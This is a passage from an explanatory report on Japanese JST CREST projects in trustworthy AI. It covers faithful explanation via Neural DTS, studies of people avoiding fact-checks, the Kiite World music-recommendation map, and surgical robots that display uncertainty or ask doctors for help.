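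According to JST's *2023年度年次報告書*, the team used JEMHopQA to identify problems in how existing language models explain their answers. *日本語マルチホップQAデータセットJEMHopQA作成時のエラー分析および修正版公開のお知らせ* (石井, 井之上 and colleagues, 2025) analyses errors in the dataset and announces a corrected version. JEMHopQA can show whether the facts a model states are right, but not whether they faithfully reflect how it reached its answer, because a model could list both release years correctly and still have guessed.

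Bekki's group instead makes the explanation part of the reasoning. It starts from dependent type semantics (DTS), a theory that defines the meaning of a sentence by what would count as a proof of it. A parser works out the grammar of each sentence, and a theorem prover then looks for a proof that one sentence follows from others. Any proof it finds is a faithful explanation, because it consists of the steps the prover took to reach its conclusion.

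A prover can use only the facts it has been given. From "every dog here is on a lead" and "Pochi is a dog here", it can prove that Pochi is on a lead. If the second sentence is instead "Pochi is a dachshund here", the proof also requires the fact that dachshunds are dogs. Neural DTS, which the team treats as central to the project, connects the logical system to a neural network that can learn from data. A proof that relies on the network would show where the learned knowledge was used, but not how the network arrived at it.

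The group proposed the Neural DTS framework in fiscal 2021, according to JST's *2021年度年次報告書*, and a learning algorithm the following year. It built a prototype in fiscal 2023. In fiscal 2024 it was still implementing and analysing the system, and it also began work on a neural version of the theorem prover. JST's annual reports give no test scores for Neural DTS, so it is best regarded as a research prototype with unknown accuracy on ordinary text.

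### Do people avoid corrections?

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to someone who won't read it. Kukita's group studied this through fact-checks, which explain why a claim is false. For *Who Does Not Benefit from Fact-checking Websites?* (2023), Tanaka, Inuzuka and colleagues asked 506 people in Japan in June 2022 to judge 20 false claims and 23 true news items about COVID-19. Every participant believed at least one false claim. They then saw links to all 43 items, labelled "true" or "false", and had to open at least five. Links labelled "false" led to corrections.

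The researchers compared each person's choices with random clicking:

score = x − ab/n

Here x is the number of corrections the person opened for claims they had believed, a is the number of false claims they believed, b is the number of links they opened, and n is 43. The paper gives the expected number as a longer sum, which simplifies to ab/n. Someone who believed seven false claims and opened ten links would open about 1.6 of the corrections for those claims by chance. If they opened only one, their score would be negative and the researchers would class them as avoiding facts.

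By this measure, 43% of participants were avoiders. They opened 7% of the corrections to claims they believed, compared with 23% of the other corrections. JST concluded that more people than expected selectively avoid fact-checks of claims they believe.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look. People who click at random would also score below zero about half the time, and the 7% is low partly because the researchers defined the group by its few clicks. Participants as a whole opened slightly more corrections to claims they believed (27%) than to claims they had rejected (25%). Tanaka and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding people with scores near zero, but that does not remove the problem.

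In a second experiment, in October 2022, Tanaka, Arai and colleagues tested 1,203 people on two days (*Fight Bias with Bias?*, 2023). On the second day, some participants saw a written appeal to look at claims they had believed. Some saw a list that put the corrections to their own false beliefs where people tend to click, such as at the beginning and end. The table gives the share of those corrections opened by participants who did not see the appeal.

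| Group, from day 1 clicks | Order of links on day 2 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiders | Random | 12% | 26% |
| Avoiders | Changed | 11% | 46% |
| Others | Random | 50% | 28% |
| Others | Changed | 50% | 51% |

With the links in random order, the two groups behaved almost identically on the second day. This suggests that the first day's grouping mostly reflected chance and a lasting habit of avoiding corrections is much rarer than 43%.

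The effect of the order is more reliable, because the researchers assigned it at random. Across both groups, people opened 49% of the relevant corrections with the changed order and 27% without it. The written appeal had no significant effect. The researchers could arrange the links this way only because each participant had already told them which claims they believed, so a real website would have trouble doing the same. The experiment measured clicks, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

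### The mid-term verdict and later work

In October 2023 JST's evaluators praised the team's academic results, especially its algorithms combining theoretical linguistics with deep learning. They found that the work on reasoning and the work on communicating explanations were not always sufficiently linked, and strongly urged the groups to cooperate more closely. They also noted that the project had no public application yet, though joint research with companies was beginning to produce results.

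Later work on the human side moved closer to the project's original aim of explaining through conversation. By fiscal 2024 Kukita's group had built a dialogue system that presents corrections interactively. A preliminary trial suggested that it might help people revise false beliefs, but JST published no figures. Kurohashi's group had collected more than 20,000 utterances from conversations about film recommendations, labelled with the speakers' knowledge and interests. The group used this data to design a model that takes the listener's knowledge and interests into account in its replies.

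There is less evidence that the technical and human sides of the project worked together. The annual report for fiscal 2024 presents results by group, and none of its eight representative papers has more than one of the four group leaders as an author. The team has not yet published a test of whether people can tell a faithful explanation from one that only sounds right, which would need both kinds of expertise.

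JST reported in February 2025 that the team was working with companies to build knowledge bases for industrial information and to implement Neural DTS. The team also held regular public seminars on misinformation and the ethics of generative AI. JST did not name any product or public service based on the research.

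## Music recommendation that users can explore and surgical robots that show uncertainty

Both of the remaining teams design for AI that will sometimes be wrong. Masataka Goto's team works on music recommendation, and Kensaku Mori's works on surgical robots. A surgical robot's mistake can injure a patient, whereas a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes of a listener's time. This difference probably explains why Goto's team could try out its ideas on the public within three years, when Mori's was still testing its robot on dummy tissue.

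### Three problems with recommendations

Goto's group, at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), builds the recommenders. Shinichi Furuya's group at Sony Computer Science Laboratories measures how the body and brain respond to music, and Yoshinori Hijikata's group at the University of Hyogo studies the psychology of recommendation. Goto (後藤) writes in the annual report for fiscal 2021, *信頼される Explorable 推薦基盤技術の実現*, that the team chose music because tastes differ clearly between people and the effect of a recommendation is fairly easy to evaluate.

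The team is concerned that recommendations can confine people to a narrow range, that people can trust them too much, and that they can steer people's choices. For example, a listener might play sad ballads for a week after a break-up, and the service might then confine them by recommending little else. If the listener accepts without question that these songs are the best ones for them, they trust the service too much. If the company puts one record label's ballads at the top of the list, it steers the listener towards that label.

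In the project summary, Goto proposes explorability, a user's ability to change how a recommender behaves and see what happens. Most research on trustworthy AI instead tries to explain a system's output or correct its training data. A listener might learn from an explanation that the service chose a ballad because they had played similar songs. With explorability, they could switch to another recommender and compare the two lists.

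The comparison directly shows how the system behaves, so it doesn't depend on the system generating a faithful explanation. But listeners can try only the settings the designers provide, and they need some idea of what a better list would look like. An explanation could help with that, and JST's evaluators described the two approaches as complementary.

### How the recommender works

The team runs its experiments on Kiite, a free service for finding songs sung by synthesised voices. AIST develops it with Crypton Future Media, which makes the singing software Hatsune Miku. In its 2025 report, JST credits the team with an original, layered mathematical framework for recommendation. JST does not list the layers, but *Kiite World* (Tsukuda, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculations behind the current service.

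The recommender starts with a network of points that represent songs, their creators and listeners. Lines join listeners to their favourite songs, creators to their own songs, and songs to others that sound similar. A neural network turns each listener and each song into a list of numbers, called a vector. The score of song i for listener u is the dot product of their vectors:

score = u · i

Training adjusts the vectors so that songs the listener likes score higher than songs they reject. A thumbs up, a favourite or an addition to a playlist counts as a like, and a thumbs down as a rejection. In its standard form, the training error for a liked song i and a rejected song j is:

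error = −ln σ(u · i − u · j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The error is about 2.1 if the rejected song scores two points higher than the liked one and about 0.1 if it scores two points lower, so training changes the vectors less in the second case.

Most recommenders don't show users these vectors. Kiite World, which opened on 19 July 2023 with more than 440,000 songs, turns the vectors into a two-dimensional map of all the songs. Each listener who has published a selection of songs also has a "home" on the map.

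The map is hard to draw because a song with a high score is not always close to the listener. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, a listener is at (2, 1), song A at (1, 1) and song B at (3, −2). Song B scores 4 and song A scores 3, but song B is more than three times as far away. An ordinary map would put song A, the weaker recommendation, next to the listener's home. Tsukuda and colleagues changed the mapping method, UMAP, to use the dot product instead of ordinary distance. They also start each day's calculation from the previous day's positions, so that the map changes gradually and users don't lose their way.

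### What users can see and change

Users move an avatar around the map and click on a song to play it. Symbols mark songs they have already heard or liked. They can publish up to 100 favourite songs as their own "music world", visit other people's worlds and listen in sync with another user. They can also see the top 100 recommendations for anyone who has published a world, according to the launch announcement, Crypton Future Media, AIST and JST's *音楽推薦に基づくマップ上で好みの楽曲を共有できる音楽発掘サービス「Kiite World」を公開* (2023).

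The map shows where the recommender has placed a song but does not explain why. The designers left the axes and genres unlabelled so that people would explore without preconceptions. Listeners therefore have to work out from the music what two nearby songs share. Because the map has only two dimensions, it also cannot preserve every relationship between the original vectors.

Moving around the map changes what a person hears, but it doesn't change the recommender. To change the recommender, users have to rate songs or switch between recommendation engines. When Kiite opened, more than a year before the CREST project began, it already let people create several engines and borrow those of others, according to Crypton Future Media, AIST and JST's *音楽印象分析・音楽推薦を駆使して楽曲と出会える音楽発掘サービス「Kiite」を公開* (2019). The project added a new recommender and, in fiscal 2022, an interface for switching between several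 settings that affect its results. Goto presents this interface as the step that let users change the recommender's behaviour.

The team has built other services around the same songs. In Kiite Cafe, people listen to a song at the same time and see who likes it. Kiite Check plays only the choruses of ten recommended songs. Goto wrote in the magazine *Kagaku* in April 2026 that these are chosen from about 580,000 songs. Kiite Report helps users analyse their own tastes.

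### A study of 2,493 users

Tsukuda and colleagues analysed more than seven months of activity by 2,493 Kiite World users. Many earlier music maps were never tested with users, and others were tested with about ten people recruited for a short trial. The researchers mainly compare their work with EmoMTB, a music map tested with eight visitors to a five-day exhibition.

They found that people who explored other users' worlds often liked songs further from their original interests. This is relevant to confinement because a recommender that relies only on a listener's past choices might never have offered those songs. Liking a song takes a deliberate click, so likes are better evidence of interest than play counts. However, users chose whose worlds to visit, and people who already enjoy unfamiliar music may visit more of them. An experiment that gave the feature to a random half of users would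 test whether exploring itself broadens what people like.

### Measuring taste and over-trust

Likes and playlists are an incomplete record of taste, so Furuya's group looks for signs of it in the body. The group began in fiscal 2020 with a simple system for measuring listeners' bodily responses. By fiscal 2022 it was also using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. JST reported in 2025 that the team had a prototype for recommending music from bodily measurements. JST gave no accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether the prototype works better than a system that uses listening history. A strong bodily response may also be hard to interpret, since people can react strongly to music they dislike.

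Hijikata's group is developing a questionnaire scale intended to measure over-trust by asking how readily people accept recommendations. In fiscal 2021, the group checked whether people answered the questions consistently and what the scores correlated with. The next year, it tested whether the scale had the expected components and measured the intended concept. JST's reports do not include the results, and in 2025 JST still described the scale as under development.

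The scale has to be combined with a measure of recommendation quality, because readily accepting songs from an excellent recommender is not over-trust.

The team ran two experiments on this in fiscal 2024. According to Goto, Furuya's group varied the accuracy of recommendations and compared people's bodily responses and ratings. Hijikata's group tested whether being able to switch engines affected people's trust in the system and their view of its performance. The annual report does not include either result, and the team has not yet published a study showing that control makes trust better founded. A rise in trust alone would not show this, because people might trust a bad recommender more simply because they enjoy having a switch. The team could test it by combining the two experiments, giving people good and bad recommenders with and without the switch, and checking whether those with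 the switch were better at telling them apart.

### The verdict on Goto's project

In October 2023, JST's evaluators praised Goto's team for defining the three problems, for close cooperation between its groups and for developing its research through services in public use. They described this quick cycle of research, development and use as a new way to study trusted AI. For the second half of the project, they asked for more work on measuring taste and on the acceptance scale, and hoped user feedback would lead to new services.

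The 2025 evaluation of the whole research area also praised Kiite, and JST counted 12 awards and 228 media reports for the team. JST says users are highly satisfied and often hold their own events on Kiite World. This is good evidence that people enjoy the service, but it does not show whether they trust its recommendations too much.

### Mori's team: uncertainty in surgical images

Mori's team wants medical AI to show its ambiguity, meaning the uncertainty in its judgements. Mori's group at Nagoya University analyses medical images, and Yasuhisa Hasegawa's group builds a robot for keyhole surgery. The third group works on fine movements under a microscope. Tomohiro Kawahara of Kyushu Institute of Technology led it at first, and Tadayoshi Aoyama of Nagoya had taken over by fiscal 2022.

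The team says on its website, JST CREST Trustworthy AI, that it expects doctors who see the uncertainty in a suggestion to make their own decisions more actively, and that it believes AI can earn trust this way. Experiments would need to test whether doctors do so, since they might also ignore the display or find it distracting.

The first task is to mark organs, blood vessels and instruments in an image. A typical program does this by giving each pixel a probability for each kind of structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rates one pixel as 98% likely to be artery, 1% fat and 1% something else. It rates another as 55% artery, 40% fat and 5% something else. It would label both as artery, and a display that showed only the labels would hide the difference. One common measure of the uncertainty is entropy:

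H = −Σ p ln p

This comes to 0.11 for the first pixel and 0.85 for the second, where the maximum for three possibilities is 1.10. The program could colour the second pixel differently to warn the surgeon.

Mori's (森) annual report for fiscal 2021, *あいまい性を表現する Reliable Interventional AI Robotics*, describes using the uncertainty of a program's inferences to recognise structures in CT scans and in video from inside the abdomen, but does not specify a formula. The next year the group used active learning, in which a program selects the images that would be most useful for a person to label. This reduces the labelling work for doctors, who have little time for it. One of the group's papers bases the selection on separate confidence values for each kind of structure. The group also checked whether the program's outputs were consistent, as another indication of how far to rely on them.

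All these methods use uncertainty to improve the program rather than to inform a surgeon. Probabilities shown to a surgeon must be accurate. If a program gives a 98% probability to each of its labels for 1,000 pixels, about 980 of those labels should be correct. A program that gives 98% but is right only 80% of the time would mislead a surgeon more than one that gave no percentage. The team listed measuring reliability among its research tasks, but its annual reports for fiscal 2021 to 2023 do not include this kind of check.

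### A robot that holds tissue

In keyhole surgery, an assistant often pulls on tissue to keep it taut while the surgeon works. Hasegawa's group is trying to give this job to a robot. The group first built a simulation of soft tissue and a model that infers from a camera image where to grip, which way to pull and how hard.

In fiscal 2022 the group tested a robot that helps hold tissue at three points. The software uses a compressed description of the tissue's state to predict how it will respond to each possible movement, then selects the movement with the best predicted result. The researchers tested the robot on dummy tissue with different sizes and properties, and Mori reports that it worked well despite the variation. The annual report gives no success rates or number of trials. Dummy tissue does not bleed or move as the patient breathes, so the test is only an early step towards surgery.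 Mori's reports for fiscal 2021 to 2023 do not mention any test of the robot on patients.

### A robot that asks for help

The group then gave the robot a way to use its own uncertainty, which Mori describes in the annual report for fiscal 2023. It works as follows:

1. A model trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, proposes the robot's next action.
2. The software calculates how confident the model is in that action.
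3. If confidence is high, the robot acts.
4. If confidence is low, the robot asks the doctor to show it the best action.

The group also built a voice interface so that doctors could work with the robot.

Much depends on where the designers set the threshold between high and low confidence. In this invented example, a robot has to choose 1,000 actions over ten operations:

| Robot's confidence | Actions | Wrong if the robot acts alone |
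|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 6 |
| 80% to 95% | 300 | 30 |
| Below 80% | 100 | 40 |

If the doctor always demonstrates the right action and takes 20 seconds to do so, a robot with a 95% threshold asks for help 400 times and makes 6 mistakes. That is 40 interruptions per operation, which take more than 13 minutes. Lowering the threshold to 80% reduces the requests to 100 and the interruptions to just over three minutes per operation, but exposes the patients to 36 mistakes instead of 6.

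The better threshold depends on how much harm a mistake can do. A slightly loose grip may delay the operation by only a few seconds, so the lower threshold might be reasonable for gripping. Near a large blood vessel, even the higher one might be too low. However, a surgeon who has to answer 40 requests may stop giving each one proper attention.

Neither threshold would prevent the six mistakes that the robot makes with high confidence. Such mistakes are likely to become more common when an operation differs from anything in the robot's training, which is when the surgeon most needs a warning. Mori reports that the robot can now ask for help when its output is very ambiguous, but doesn't give the threshold or the number of mistakes avoided. JST's 2025 report lists the team's evaluation of a surgical robot that communicates with people, but also gives no results.

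### Guiding fine hand movements

Aoyama's group uses uncertainty more gradually. One application is intracytoplasmic sperm injection, a fertility treatment in which a specialist injects a single sperm into an egg under a microscope. The specialist must touch the cells as little as possible to avoid damaging them.

The group recorded experts' movements, trained a model to infer the ideal path from them, and built a system that applies force to guide a beginner's hand along that path. The model expresses the path as probabilities, which determine how the operator and the robot share the force. The guidance is firm when the estimate is reliable, but when it is ambiguous, the guidance weakens so the operator can easily move another way.

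A simple version of this idea would treat the guidance as a spring:

F = c × k × d

Here d is the hand's distance from the path, k is the stiffness of the spring and c is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1. With a hypothetical stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, a hand 1 millimetre off the path would feel a pull of 0.9 newtons at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.3 newtons at a confidence of 0.3. The operator can feel the difference without looking away from the microscope.

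This avoids the sudden change between acting and asking, but it gives beginners the least help where the model's uncertainty is high, and they may not know what to do there. A firm pull along a wrong path would be worse, since beginners have little experience to help them resist it.

Mori reports that guidance shortened task time and reduced pipette collisions in tests of the prototype. The annual report does not give the size of either effect, the number of people tested or the material they handled. It mentions adjusting the force to ambiguity as a further function, so the improvements may come from guidance in general. To isolate the value of showing uncertainty, the group would have to compare guidance whose force varies with ambiguity with guidance whose force stays constant.

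This part of the project is the closest to practical use. By February 2025 the team had applied for a patent on a system to support assisted reproduction. Nagoya University was preparing a joint development project with a microscope manufacturer, a medical university and a research institute.

### The verdict on Mori's project

In October 2023, JST's evaluators praised the team for working in a field of great social need and for technical results that might lead to products. They also urged it to work faster and to do more things that existing image analysis and surgical robots cannot. They wanted the groups to work together on turning ambiguity into trustworthiness, and asked the team to develop methods and measures for evaluating this and to demonstrate it in practice.

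By the end of fiscal 2023, the team had added the robot's requests for help and the adjustable guidance, and its groups had studied how to use ambiguity when presenting information. These put the idea into practice, but they are not the measures the evaluators had asked for, and JST's February 2025 report describes no such measures for the team either. The report acknowledges that evaluation with users may be difficult for projects at the trial stage in fields such as medicine, and adds that human-centred AI cannot avoid the problem.

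Researchers could first test the uncertainty display without patients, by having surgeons work through recorded operations with an AI that is sometimes wrong. Only half of the surgeons would see the AI's uncertainty. If the display leads to warranted trust, the surgeons who see it should reject more of the wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the right ones.
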